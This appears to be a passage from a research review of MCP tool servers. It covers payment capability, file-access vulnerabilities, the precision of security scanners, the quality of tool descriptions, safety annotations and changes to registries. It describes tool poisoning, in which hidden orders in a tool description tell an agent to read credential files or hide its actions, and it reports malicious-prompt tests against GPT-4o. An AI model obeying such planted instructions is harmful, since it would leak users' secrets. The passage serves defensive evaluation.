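Sorting tools by their descriptions assumes that the descriptions reveal what the tools do. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) partly tests this assumption with a program that reads only a tool's description and predicts which outside sources the tool takes data from. Human evaluators then read the source code and judged the predictions correct for 93.7% of tools, but they agreed less with the program's risk ratings after seeing the code. Descriptions therefore seem to be a good guide to where a tool gets its data, but a poorer guide to how dangerous it is.

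### Servers that handle payments

Payments are the one high-stakes activity that Stein followed closely, as part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. The model rated each server's freedom to make payments on a scale from 0 to 4:

- 0: no payment functions
- 1: information only, such as invoices or past transactions
- 2: creates a payment link or request but does not carry it out
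- 3: carries out payments through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal
- 4: carries out payments directly, as with a cryptocurrency transfer

Six raters agreed with the model in 83% of cases, with a kappa of 0.42.

The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but it is unclear which levels this includes. Stein describes the 1,578 in the text as servers that can execute payments, which would mean levels 3 and 4, but the chart caption describes them as servers with any tools for payments, which could also include levels 1 and 2. The difference matters because a server that only displays a bank balance can't lose anyone's money. The cautious reading is that at most 1,578 of the 19,388 servers, or 8%, have a dedicated tool for moving money.

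The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, while the number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, from 4,888 to 177,436. The rise in payment servers therefore doesn't show that developers were turning towards payments. If the average number of tools per server stayed about the same, payment servers kept a roughly constant share of all servers. A regulator may still care more about the absolute number than the share, since each payment server gives agents another way to spend money.

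The early figures are also approximate. Stein dated servers by when their developers created them, but used documentation from a single collection on 1 October 2025 for all those created before that month. A server created in January that gained a payment tool in August would therefore count as a payment server from January. The figures omit servers that disappeared before the collection.

The payment count covers only servers built for payments, so it leaves out general-purpose tools that may still let an agent pay. One of the solved examples in the prompt is Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands and edits files on the user's computer, and its payment rating is 0. But a model that can run any command can run a program that sends cryptocurrency, if the user's wallet is on the machine. Similarly, a model that controls a browser can use an online bank where the user has already logged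 in.

### Is software 67% of tools or 15%?

Researchers have sorted tools by the kind of work they serve as well as by what they do, and the results seem to conflict. Stein puts 67% of tools in software and information technology, while Tang and colleagues put 15% in software development and conclude that MCP has expanded beyond it.

Stein's categories come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that links 18,796 tasks to the occupations that perform them. The model first assigned each tool to one of 12 broad areas of work, then to a narrower group within that area, and finally to a single task. Human raters agreed with the broad area for 74% of tools. They agreed less often on the narrower groups and tasks, and Stein relies mainly on the broad areas. The largest area, with 119,685 tools, was the design, implementation and maintenance of information technology systems. Business, finance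 and customer service came next with 18%, followed by science with 5%.

Tang and colleagues instead merged the categories that marketplaces use for browsing into 18 domains. Software development contains 143,202 of the 953,172 tools they could place. Infrastructure, with 11.3%, is a separate domain, as are web, data and artificial intelligence. In a list of occupational tasks, much of the work in these domains belongs to the people who build and run computer systems. When Stein grouped similar servers by their wording, the clusters within the technology area included search and security, and a marketplace might not file either under software development.

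This difference in categories probably explains most of the gap, but the collections also differ. Stein's requirement of a GitHub star may favour tools for programmers, since most people who give stars are programmers. Tang and colleagues worked from source code and had no such rule. They dropped tools whose description or signature was missing or unreadable, and could not categorise some of the rest, so their percentages describe 72% of the tools they extracted. Measuring how much each of these choices contributes would require sorting one set of tools under both schemes.

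The claim that MCP has outgrown software development also implies a change over time, which a single data collection cannot show. The data do show that a marketplace visitor would put most tools in a category other than software development.

A safety evaluator can learn little from either percentage about how powerful the tools are. A tool that looks up programming documentation and a tool that runs any command both belong to software development, whereas a tool that deletes files might appear under productivity. Stein tried to estimate the stakes more directly with an O\*NET survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's money and reputation. Most action tools fell under occupations with middling scores, such as systems administration. Finance had more tools than its high score would predict. But the scores describe occupations, not individual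 tools. For example, medicine is a high-stakes profession, but the medical tools in the collection process images and do not authorise prescriptions.

### Watching a server read the wrong file

Evidence from running servers is harder to collect, and the sample in the largest study of file access shrank quickly as a result. Huang and colleagues began with 21,097 listings from nine registries and selected the open-source servers that run on the user's machine. They started as many of these as they could and requested their tools. They then used a language model to check the results for four signs of file access: a file-related call, a path among the arguments, reading, and writing.

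| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Listings from nine registries | 21,097 |
| Local open-source servers that the team tried to start | 7,222 |
| Servers whose tools the model examined | 4,806 |
| Servers with at least one sign of file access | 2,131 |
| Of these, servers outside the file category | 787 |

44% of the examined servers showed some sign of file access, nearly twice the 24% that Li and colleagues found in source code. The two figures are not directly comparable because the later study left out remote servers, which have less reason to touch the user's files, and counted any server with a tool that merely took a path as an argument. At this stage, the evidence came from a model's assessment of individual tools, which it did not call.

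The 787 servers that have file access but fall outside the file category make up 16.4% of those examined. An evaluator who looked only at servers labelled as file tools would miss more than a third of the servers with file access. A memory server has good reason to save its notes in a file, so a mismatch between category and access is not necessarily deception or error, and Huang and colleagues treat it only as a first, coarse filter.

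For the run-level test, the team looked for tools that could read files they had no business reading. An automated review of the source code singled out candidates likely to return a file's contents. For each candidate, a language model worked out which folders the tool needed, using its description, arguments, launch settings and code. The team then placed a file of fake credentials outside those folders and made three checks:

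1. They called the tool with a path to the fake credentials and no sandbox. The credentials had to appear in the response.
2. They made an ordinary call inside a sandbox that allowed only the necessary folders. The tool had to work normally.
3. They repeated the call for the credentials inside the sandbox. This time the credentials had to stay out of the response.

The second check matters because a sandbox that blocked everything would trivially pass the third. Together, the checks show the tool can read a file it does not need for its normal work.

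One case came from a Git server that Anthropic publishes. Its `git_add` tool stages files, marking them for the next saved version of a project. The tool passed the file names to a library called GitPython, which did not check that the files belonged to the project. The team staged the fake credentials from outside the project folder, then called a second tool that displays staged changes, which returned the credentials. A version released in January 2026 fixed the flaw. The code of `git_add` contained no obvious file-reading operation, because the library read the files. A code search that skips libraries would have missed this file access, and the description did not indicate it either.

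Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 cases. In 136, the planted text appeared word for word in the response; in the other 14, the team relied on different evidence, such as a change to a file. An attacker would rarely need much skill, since 144 cases worked with a plain path and only six required a specially built document or image. In 38 cases, the path got around a check the developer had written.

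Dividing the 150 cases by 4,806 or 21,097 would not give a meaningful rate of vulnerable servers. Each case is a tool paired with a set of permitted folders, so one server can contribute several. The team also chose candidates that looked likely to fail, and could test only the servers it managed to run.

The cases also depend on the team's judgment of which folders a tool should be able to open. A language model drafted these boundaries, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured its accuracy. If a boundary was too tight, normal tool behavior would look like a security flaw. The test could also miss a tool that overwrites or deletes files, because it mostly detects leaks that appear in a response. The researchers sent the harmful arguments to the server themselves, so the results show what a server allows but not how often a model would make such a call.

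A run-level result is the strongest evidence of what a server can do, but it is also the narrowest, because it applies only to the version and settings that the researchers ran. Padilla points out that a deployed server may differ from its published form because it is an older version, has added wrapper code or uses the operator's own configuration.

### How scanner errors change a rate

Most large surveys rely on automated scanners, and a scanner's mistakes can change a rate several times over. Kraishan is unusual in measuring them. The scanner in that census matched 31 text patterns against the code of 14,353 servers to find eight kinds of weakness. One of these is command injection, a flaw that lets text from a caller reach the command line as an instruction. (A server that openly offers a shell needs no such flaw, so this is not a count of servers with a shell.)

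The scanner reported command injection in 152 servers, or 1.06%. Kraishan read 42 of these reports, each from a different server, and judged 7 correct. The share of a scanner's reports that are correct is its precision, here 7/42, or 0.17. Multiplying the reported rate by the precision gives the corrected rate:

$$\frac{152}{14{,}353} \times \frac{7}{42} \approx 0.18\%$$

That is about 25 servers instead of 152. The confidence interval runs from 0.09% to 0.32%, so even its upper end is less than a third of the reported rate. Kraishan did the same for six other weaknesses:

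| Weakness | Reported | Precision | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access without authentication | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Software dependency with no fixed version | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetching addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
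| Passing on a caller's credential | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |

There were no reports of the eighth weakness, hidden instructions in tool descriptions, but the scanner had recovered tool definitions from only about a third of the repositories.

The scanner's precision is high when a short piece of text is enough to identify a weakness. For example, a dependency without a fixed version can be identified from one line. Command injection is harder to detect because it depends on where text came from and where it goes next, which a pattern cannot follow. Because precision varies by weakness, correcting for it changes the ranking as well as the size of the numbers. Before correction, command injection looks more common than passing on a caller's credential; afterwards it is a third as common. Applying the scanner's overall precision in the sample, 0.56, to every weakness would have left command injection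 at 0.59%, more than three times too high.

The correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for weaknesses the scanner missed. Kraishan also read 120 files without any reports and found a real weakness in two, or 1.7%. Kraishan treats this rate as small, but the scan covered 248,817 files. If the 120 were typical, the scanner missed problems in about 4,000 files, which is close to the 4,719 findings it reported. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the true number could be a third as large or three times as large. Kraishan is right to call the corrected rates lower bounds, but they may be further below the truth than Kraishan implies. The labels also come from one person, who counted every doubtful case as a false alarm.

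Other scanners raise far more alerts. Chen and colleagues ran existing security scanners on the MCPZoo collection, and the scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. The team checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also often disagreed about the same servers.

Halving the 96.89% to about 48% would not give the share of risky servers, because one server can have many alerts. If each alert has an even chance of being correct, independently of the others, a server with five alerts has a 97% chance of a real problem, compared with 50% for a server with one. To correct the rate for servers, someone has to check whole servers, or at least know how many alerts each one has and how often they are wrong together. Uncorrected, the 96.89% mainly shows that these scanners cannot separate risky servers from safe ones.

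Language models have not solved the problem so far. For *Hunt Them All*, the security company Trend Micro gave an agent based on Google's Gemini access to the source code of about 19,000 servers, and the agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent using the same model removed obvious errors and kept just over 15,000 reports, or more than 85%. The researchers then gave a random 2,287 of the reports to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438, or 19%. Trend Micro reviewed those 438 by hand, which can expose the remaining false alarms but not any real flaws that Claude wrongly rejected.

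## The quality of tool descriptions and safety labels

A model normally chooses a tool without seeing its code, so a vague or wrong definition can lead even a capable model to pick the wrong tool or fill in the wrong arguments. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a popular Yahoo Finance server. The description of its `get_historical_stock_prices` tool included the instruction "Either use period parameter or use start and end", but it didn't define the start and end arguments or give a date format. When a user asked what had happened around last March, the model used `period` instead and fetched several years of prices.

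The user in that example got a slow and expensive answer, but a similar gap in the description of a tool that spends money or deletes files could do real harm. Hasan and colleagues also quote the entire description of a tool on PayPal's official server: "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." This gives a model no indication of whether the customer receives the invoice immediately.

### Four separate properties

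A claim that tool definitions are good or bad may refer to any of four properties:

- The input schema is valid, so a host can read it and check a call against it.
- The tool has a description.
- The description is complete and accurate enough for a model to use the tool correctly.
- The tool carries safety annotations.

A tool can have any of these without the others. The weather tool shown earlier has a valid schema, a description and two annotations, but its definition doesn't explain what happens if two towns share a name. A program can check schemas and detect missing descriptions or annotations. Assessing completeness requires judgment, and assessing accuracy also requires comparing the definition with the tool's code or behaviour.

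### Schemas are valid and descriptions exist

Running servers almost always meet the formal requirements. None of the 2,766 tools in Afsar's random draw had a serious schema fault, such as a missing schema or an invalid type, and only 7 had no description. The draw covered 195 servers, so the true share of running servers with such a schema fault is probably below about 1.5%. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 100 servers with many GitHub stars, where all 1,856 tools had a name, a description and a schema. The software kits that developers use to write servers can generate schemas from ordinary code, which probably explains much of this.

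Before sorting their 1,328,233 tools by function, Tang and colleagues dropped 271,427 (20%) because they had a missing or unreadable description or no function signature (the line of code that names a function's arguments). Taken at face value, this would make these defects about 80 times as common as missing descriptions were in Afsar's sample.

Most of the gap could come from how the two studies obtained the definitions. Afsar asked each running server for its tools and received the text that a model would receive. Tang and colleagues looked for that text in source code. A Python developer may put the description in the call that registers the tool or in the docstring, a block of text at the top of a function. Other developers store it in a separate object or write a wrapper that builds many tools at once. If the extraction program fails to find the text, the dataset has no description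 for a tool that works normally. Tang and colleagues also excluded any tool with a missing signature, even if its server would have sent a valid schema.

The samples also differ. Afsar's contains only packages from the JavaScript index that run locally and started successfully, while Tang and colleagues included abandoned and broken projects. Tang and colleagues don't report how many tools they dropped for each reason, so the 20% can't be used to estimate how many tools lack descriptions. Running their extractor on the code of Afsar's 195 servers would show how much of the 20% is extraction error.

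### Two ways to count defects

Two large studies judged the content of tool descriptions. Hasan and colleagues used 856 tools from 103 servers, which they queried live in August 2025. The sample is curated, because the servers came from four earlier benchmark papers whose researchers had chosen them for their own tests. Three language models rated each description from 1 to 5 on purpose, guidance on use, limitations, explanation of arguments, length and examples. If the models' average score on any of these was below 3, it counted as a defect. For example, the purpose of a tool called `airbnb_search` was labelled "unclear" because one model gave it a 2, although the other two gave it a 3.

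*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and older collection of 10,831 servers, gathered from GitHub and four marketplaces by March 2025. The researchers extracted each tool's description and code, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini compare the two and list any problems. The model grouped similar problems into 18 categories as it went. The table lists the main ones alongside the six from Hasan and colleagues.

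| Defect | Hasan and colleagues, share of 856 tools | Wang and colleagues, cases in 10,831 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose unclear | 56.0% | 3,572 |
| No guidance on when to use the tool | 89.3% | 2,972 |
| Limits missing or unclear | 89.8% | 1,137 |
| Arguments poorly explained | 84.3% | 1,285 with no explanation, 3,449 with a wrong one |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% | no such category |
| Examples missing or poor | 77.9% | no such category |
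| Return value not described | no such category | 3,093 |
| Code does something undeclared | no such category | 931 |
| Side effects missing | no such category | 773 |
| Description promises something the code lacks | no such category | 572 |
| Irrelevant detail | no such category | 2,904 |
| Tool name repeated | no such category | 7,894 |

Hasan and colleagues found at least one defect in 97.1% of descriptions, but their standard is demanding. They expected at least three or four sentences, plus examples and limitations, so the weather tool's one-line description would have several defects, although most models could use the tool without difficulty. Their finding that 56% have an unclear purpose is more informative, but a description could still fail by a fraction of a point, and no human rater checked the scores. The three models agreed well on everything except examples, where their agreement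 was moderate, but they could have made the same mistakes.

Hasan and colleagues found usage guidance missing or poor in 89% of tools, while Wang and colleagues' 2,972 cases equal only 27% of their server count. The difference probably comes more from the questions asked than from the servers. A rater who must score every description for guidance will notice whenever it is missing, but a model that simply lists problems will often leave this out. The two standards also conflict, since Wang and colleagues penalise clutter and Hasan and colleagues penalise brevity, so a change that improves a description on one scale could worsen it on the other.

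Wang and colleagues report that 73% of servers have repeated tool names, the most common defect they found. The percentage is 7,894 cases divided by 10,831 servers, but elsewhere the paper describes such counts as tools or instances. The denominator is also doubtful, because the team classed 2,436 servers as "invalid" when sorting them by programming language, and the declaration methods it recognised account for at most 8,434 servers. Many of the 10,831 therefore had no extracted description to judge. A shared name such as `read_file` is also a problem only if a user installs two servers that use it and the host doesn't tell them apart.

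Mismatches between descriptions and code are more worrying for safety. A model that reads an incomplete description may call a tool without knowing that it overwrites data. Wang and colleagues found 931 cases of undeclared behaviour and 773 of missing side effects, but they give no error rate for GPT-4o mini's labels. Kraishan found that most of the scanner's command injection reports were wrong, which is a good reason to treat such counts as leads to check.

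The 84.3% figure for poorly explained arguments may also be too high, because developers often explain arguments in the schema instead of the main description. Shi and colleagues checked both in a set of popular servers. They found that 65% of main descriptions only named the tool's basic function, but 77% of tools had argument descriptions with some practical constraint, such as which inputs the tool accepts. Only 9.7% had empty or uninformative argument descriptions. A survey based on main descriptions alone can therefore miss guidance that the model receives.

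Official servers did no better than community ones on any of Hasan and colleagues' six scales. The sample included only 23 official servers, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the PayPal example shows that large companies don't always write useful descriptions.

### One description rewritten

The Yahoo Finance description could be repaired as follows, provided that the schema defines the two date arguments, as a modified copy of the server does:

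```text
Return past share prices for one company from Yahoo Finance.
For a particular span of time, set start_date and end_date
(both yyyy-mm-dd) and leave out period. Set end_date one day
after the last day you need: for prices up to 31 March, use
1 April. If both dates are the same, the result is empty.
Use period only for requests such as "the past month".
```

The new text names the arguments, gives their format and explains when to use each. The rule about the end date is not obvious from the tool's name or schema. Hasan and colleagues learned it from test calls, including one for a single day that returned nothing. A language model that rewrites descriptions without running the tools or reading their code may produce a fluent guess. Even with records of real calls, the rewriting model Hasan and colleagues used, GPT-4.1 mini, added a confused note about a "contradiction" to this tool's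 limitations.

### What better descriptions change

Wang and colleagues tested how the wording of tool descriptions affects which tool a model chooses. For each of ten server types, they wrote variants with identical code whose descriptions were good or poor on one dimension. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so that only the descriptions could guide the choice. GPT-4o mini then picked a tool for each of 1,000 requests, which ranged from "Read file." to detailed instructions with a full path.

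| Dimension | Chosen with a good description | Chosen with a poor one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear function and conditions for use | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 points |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 points |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 points |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 points |

A clear statement of function helped most with very short requests, adding 14.2 points. For the most detailed requests, accuracy mattered slightly more. The paper reports a statistically significant effect for conciseness, but the difference was 106 choices to 91, which could easily be chance. Random identifiers hid the tool names, so the experiment provides no evidence that repeated names confuse a model.

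In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues collected ten groups of five real servers with similar functions and rewrote the description of one server in each group. The model chose that server 72% of the time, ranging from 65% for location services to 81% for file tools. The paper compares this with the 20% expected from a random choice, but it doesn't report how often the model chose the same servers before the rewrite, and some may already have been chosen more often than the others. Still, a rate of 72% across ten groups is hard to explain unless wording has a large effect. Such an effect also means that server developers can attract calls to their code by writing better descriptions, regardless of the code's quality.

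Hasan and colleagues measured completed tasks, because choosing a different but equivalent tool doesn't make an agent more successful. They used MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks with 202 tools on 18 real servers. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the tool descriptions, and four models attempted the tasks with the new versions. The median gain in success rate across the four models was 5.85 percentage points. Of the 24 combinations of model and task area, 13 improved and four got worse. The "16.67% of cases" in the abstract refers to these four combinations, not to individual tasks.

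For three of the models, Hasan and colleagues took the original-description results from the earlier MCP-Universe paper. Differences in those models' results may therefore reflect the two teams' set-ups, including a different search server, as well as the new wording. They ran only Qwen3-Next-80B with both sets of descriptions. It completed 36 tasks with the original descriptions and 49 with the rewritten ones, a statistically significant gain.

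The same problem affects the reported median increase of 67% in steps per task with better descriptions. The increase appears only in the three models with borrowed baselines. For Qwen3-Next, the average fell from 9.46 steps to 6.97. However, this model was given shorter rewritten descriptions, without examples or explanations of arguments. The paper also reports that 74% of its tasks took more steps, which is hard to reconcile with a lower average. Longer descriptions take up more of the model's context, but it is unclear whether they make agents take more steps.

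Adding more text to a tool description doesn't always help. On 40 finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 16 with the original descriptions, 23 with full rewrites and 27 with descriptions that contained only the purpose and usage guidance. Removing the examples made no statistically significant difference in any of the five combinations that Hasan and colleagues tested. This weakens the case for counting a missing example as a defect, although the groups of tasks were small enough that a modest effect could have gone undetected.

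### Safety annotations

Annotations are much less common than descriptions. In Afsar's random sample, 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%) had no annotations, compared with 41.5% in the curated set. Server authors seem to decide once for the whole server. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none.

This pattern means that the 2,766 tools are closer to 194 independent observations. About 63% of servers have no annotations, plus or minus about seven points. The curated figure is far less certain because it comes from only 16 running servers, and one large server could shift it considerably. Afsar concludes that curation makes annotations look more common than they are, since curated sets contain many of the protocol's reference servers, which tend to have annotations.

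That explanation may be right for Afsar's set, but it doesn't hold for every curated set. In Shi and colleagues' collection of popular servers, only 325 of 1,856 tools had annotations. The other 82.5% had none, a larger share than in the random draw. Their data may be about six months older, and a few large servers could again have skewed the result. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that tools on popular servers are better labeled, or correct for curation by subtracting 17 points.

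Developers annotate their own tools, so these rates measure how often they provide labels, not how often the labels are true. Neither Afsar nor Shi and colleagues tested the labels against the tools' behaviour. A label that is accurate for the developer can also be wrong for another user. For example, `execute_sql` may be read-only with its developer's database account but not with an administrator's.

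A missing safety label may cause an unnecessary request for approval, while a host that relies on a false read-only label may skip an approval that the user needed. Evaluators could look for false labels by running tools labeled read-only in a sandbox and checking whether anything changed, though they would catch only the changes that their test calls triggered.

### The search for hidden instructions

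A malicious author can also hide an attack in a tool's description by adding an order such as "read the user's password file before calling this tool". Security researchers call this tool poisoning. Kraishan scanned 14,353 servers for four signs of it: attempts to override earlier instructions, orders to hide actions from the user, demands to read credential files, and commands inside attention-grabbing tags like those in published attacks. The scanner found none of these.

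Kraishan gives an upper limit of 0.027%, or about four servers. The calculation allows for chance, but it assumes that the scanner read every server's descriptions and would have recognised every hidden instruction. In fact, it recovered definitions from only 4,238 repositories. If each of those counts as one server, the same formula gives

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2} = \frac{3.84}{4{,}238+3.84} \approx 0.09\%$$

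where *n* is the number of servers and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The limit is three times as high, and it still assumes perfect detection.

Pattern matching would miss instructions that are written in unusual words or another language, encoded, or assembled only when the program runs. It would also miss attacks in a tool's output, which reaches the model after the call. Kraishan's patterns skip comments and docstrings to avoid false alarms. If that rule also applied to this search, it would have excluded docstrings, where many Python developers write their tool descriptions. An attacker can also imitate honest wording, because good descriptions contain instructions to the model too. For example, "set the recipient to this address" could be theft, but it has the same grammar as useful advice such as "set end_date one day later".

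Kraishan acknowledges that disguised attacks could escape the scanner. The result is decent evidence that crude copies of published attacks are rare in the registry's open-source code, but it can't rule out a few carefully written attacks. A single poisoned server could matter a lot if many people installed it.

### Whether to repair descriptions before a test

An evaluator who builds a safety test from public servers has to decide whether to correct misleading tool descriptions. Suppose an agent overwrites a customer's records with a tool described only as "saving" them. The model and the server's author are each partly responsible for that failure. If the evaluator corrected the description and the agent still made the same mistake, that would be much stronger evidence against the model. But the corrected test would no longer include an error that real users of that server could face.

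The best solution is to run each case with both the published and the repaired descriptions. This doesn't require a second set of servers, because Hasan and colleagues built a component that replaces descriptions on their way to the model without changing the server's code. The difference between the two failure rates estimates how much the wording contributes. If an evaluator can run only one version, published wording is better for studying agents in use, and repaired wording is better for comparing how well models make decisions when they have the facts.

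Repairing descriptions can also change a safety result more than one would expect from correcting a few facts. Shi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 792 malicious prompts designed to exploit known flaws in real servers. With the original descriptions, 56.6% of attempts succeeded. Adding warnings about each tool's specific risks lowered the rate to 6.7%. Warnings about the wrong risks lowered it to 9.9%, so much of the benefit may come from making the model more suspicious in general. The test included no harmless requests, so it did not measure whether the model also refused legitimate work. To repair descriptions without prompting the model to be suspicious, an evaluator should therefore correct the explanation of what the tool does and how to call it, but add no new warnings.

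## How published servers change after they are sampled

The description an evaluator copies from a public server today may be different next month. A server can disappear if its author deletes the package or stops running the service. Its registry entry can change if the author rewrites the summary or moves the service to a new web address. Its tools can also change while its name stays the same. For example, a new release of `weather-mcp` might add a tool that emails storm warnings, which would turn a read-only server into one that can take actions.

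Registry data reliably show only changes to a server's advertised entry. The official registry keeps each published version with its date, so researchers can compare descriptions, package names and remote addresses over time. It holds no tool definitions, so it does not record changes to the tools themselves. It also does a poor job of showing which servers have disappeared, because an entry usually stays after its package or service is gone. Server authors can mark an entry as deprecated, but Lane (2026) found in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You* that only about 1.5% of 20,359 servers had ever used the status. Deprecated status applies to the whole server, so an author who plans to drop one tool has no standard way to announce it.

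### Changes between published versions

By August 2026, 8,900 of the servers in Kraishan's census (about 41%) had more than one published version. Kraishan compared each version with the next and found that the description, packages or remote addresses had changed for 4,547 of these servers (51.1%). In 40.6%, at least one change was what Kraishan calls silent drift, where every identifier stays the same, as when an author rewrites the description of an unchanged package.

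| Change | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

Most cases of "silent drift" are less alarming than the term sounds. The 40.6% comes to about 3,600 servers, and the descriptions of 3,242 of them had been rewritten. Kraishan always counts a rewritten description as silent, even if the only change is a corrected spelling mistake. These descriptions are the registry's summaries of the servers, which are separate from the tool descriptions that a model reads. Every change also came with a new version record, so a program that monitors the registry could detect it, although the protocol doesn't alert people who have already installed the server.

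The 370 address changes matter more for security. If a host follows the new entry, the user's requests, and possibly their credentials, go to a different machine. Most of these moves are probably routine, as Kraishan says, since developers often change hosting companies. But nobody can tell a migration from a takeover with registry data alone, because an attacker using a stolen publisher account would leave the same record. The 4.2% figure understates how often remote servers move, because many of the 8,900 servers had no remote address. An operator can also replace the software behind an unchanged address without leaving any record in the registry.

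Kraishan found that servers with silent drift had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity scanner finding, and suggests using drift as an easy-to-check warning sign. The comparison doesn't adjust for project size. Large, active projects publish more versions and contain more code for a scanner to match, so size could account for much of the association.

### How fast the entries go out of date

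Version records show what changed, but it is hard to tell from them how quickly a saved copy of the registry goes out of date. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measured this with 120 snapshots taken over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Among servers that appeared in enough snapshots to compare, 75.2% never changed in any field, including the version number. The most active 5% accounted for 61.2% of all changes.

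Descriptions changed slowly. Of the servers listed at the start, 3.3% had a new description within 30 days and 6.85% within 89 days. Afsar cites a higher figure from Bharti, that 8.6% of servers ever rewrote their description. A count that includes servers added during the period could well be higher than 6.85%, because new servers change their descriptions most often. Bharti recorded 7.0 description changes per 1,000 server-days (a server-day is one server listed for one day) in a server's first week, and 0.7 by the tenth week.

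These figures look much lower than Kraishan's 36.4%, but that is a share of servers with several versions. As a share of the whole registry, it is

$$\frac{3{,}242}{21{,}643} \approx 15\%$$

Kraishan's records also go back to September 2025, so they cover up to 11 months instead of three. They include changes made within hours of publication, which Bharti's snapshots can miss. At least half of the servers that changed in Kraishan's data first changed on the day they appeared, and three quarters did within about a week. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed. That would apply only to the fifth of the registry that changed at all, and only when someone installs a server on its first day, because someone who installs it a month later gets the corrected entry.

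Bharti also identifies an easy mistake. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. Assuming that each day's changes fall on servers at random, the share changed after 30 days would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.01465)^{30} \approx 36\%$$

The measured share was 11.9% because the same busy servers kept changing. An evaluator who relied on the daily rate would replace a sample far too early.

Newly added servers are a bigger problem for an old sample than rewritten descriptions. The registry in Bharti's snapshots grew from 3,510 servers in April to 18,966 in July, so more than four fifths of the servers listed in July could not have been in a sample drawn in April. Most of the text in that sample would still be current, but the sample would no longer represent the registry.

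Comparing a stored hash (a short fingerprint of the text) with each server's current description catches every rewrite and takes very little effort. Rechecking only the servers that have changed most in the past is much less effective. When Bharti tested this method by rechecking 5% of the registry, it caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed, because too few descriptions had changed before for past changes to be a useful guide.

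### Servers that disappear

Entries almost never leave the official registry permanently. In Bharti's data, 885 servers were missing from at least one snapshot, but only 133 were missing at the end. Nearly all the others came back with identical content, which suggests brief faults in the registry or the download. Publishers can't withdraw an entry, so the low disappearance rate is weak evidence that the servers still exist.

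Source code disappears more often. Glama's *Backing up the MCP ecosystem* (2025) reports that 325 of the repositories behind its marketplace, about 3%, were deleted in the marketplace's first ten months, and that the company then decided to back up every open-source server. In Kraishan's census, 2,548 of the 17,190 servers with a GitHub address, or 15%, pointed to a repository that could not be found. Some of those addresses may never have worked for the public, because a private repository or a mistyped address looks the same as a deleted one. A package may also remain on npm after its source is gone.

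Remote servers are the least stable. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports weekly checks, over three months, of 1,869 remote servers listed on Smithery. The share that responded properly fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The paper's introduction gives this drop of 20.7 percentage points as the share of servers that were unavailable, but the share unavailable in the twelfth week was 48%. Many of these servers' addresses still answered. The most common error was "bad request", which means that something at the address received the message and rejected it. Liu and colleagues attribute such errors to faulty deployments after updates, but a server that had started to require an extra setting could give the same reply.

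Servers found in Padilla's internet scans disappeared much faster than those listed on Smithery. Of 464 servers confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Padilla suggests several harmless causes: temporary previews of unfinished software, restarts on shared hosting services, developers' laptops going offline, and automated tests that start a server and then remove it. People don't usually list such servers in a marketplace, which probably explains much of the difference.

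The 41.6% loss comes from a single three-day interval and includes servers that were only briefly offline. It also shouldn't be extended to longer periods, because short-lived servers probably account for most of the early losses, just as busy servers account for most changes in the registry. A constant loss of 41.6% every three days would leave two of the 464 servers after a month.

Servers that Padilla rated as critical risks were more likely to stay online. Only 9 of those 41 had gone (22%), compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). According to Padilla, the critical servers, which let anyone run commands without a password, stay online because they support real work. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who scans the internet and returns a few days later to build a test will find that critical servers make up a larger share of those still online than they did in the scan.

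### Tools that change under the same name

Researchers have to compare versions of a server's software to see how its tools change. Liu and colleagues downloaded 9,273 versions of 515 servers from npm and compared the tools in each server's first version with those in its latest. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped 22.1%. The number of tools per server, the number of arguments and the length of descriptions tended to grow.

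These servers are unusually active, with an average of 18 versions each, whereas Lane found that 59.5% of servers in the official registry had published only once. The rates therefore describe well-maintained servers better than typical ones. Many of the modifications were small, since the most common change on npm was a new tool description, though this can still change which tool a model picks. Lane points out that automated checks for incompatible changes cover a tool's structure and miss a rewritten description.

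Growth in the number of tools matters especially to safety evaluators because it can give an agent new powers without anyone installing a new server. Bharti tracked 861 servers whose registry descriptions state how many tools they have. Over 89 days, the stated number rose 248 times and fell 17 times. These counts are the server developers' own claims, but they agree with the trend on npm.

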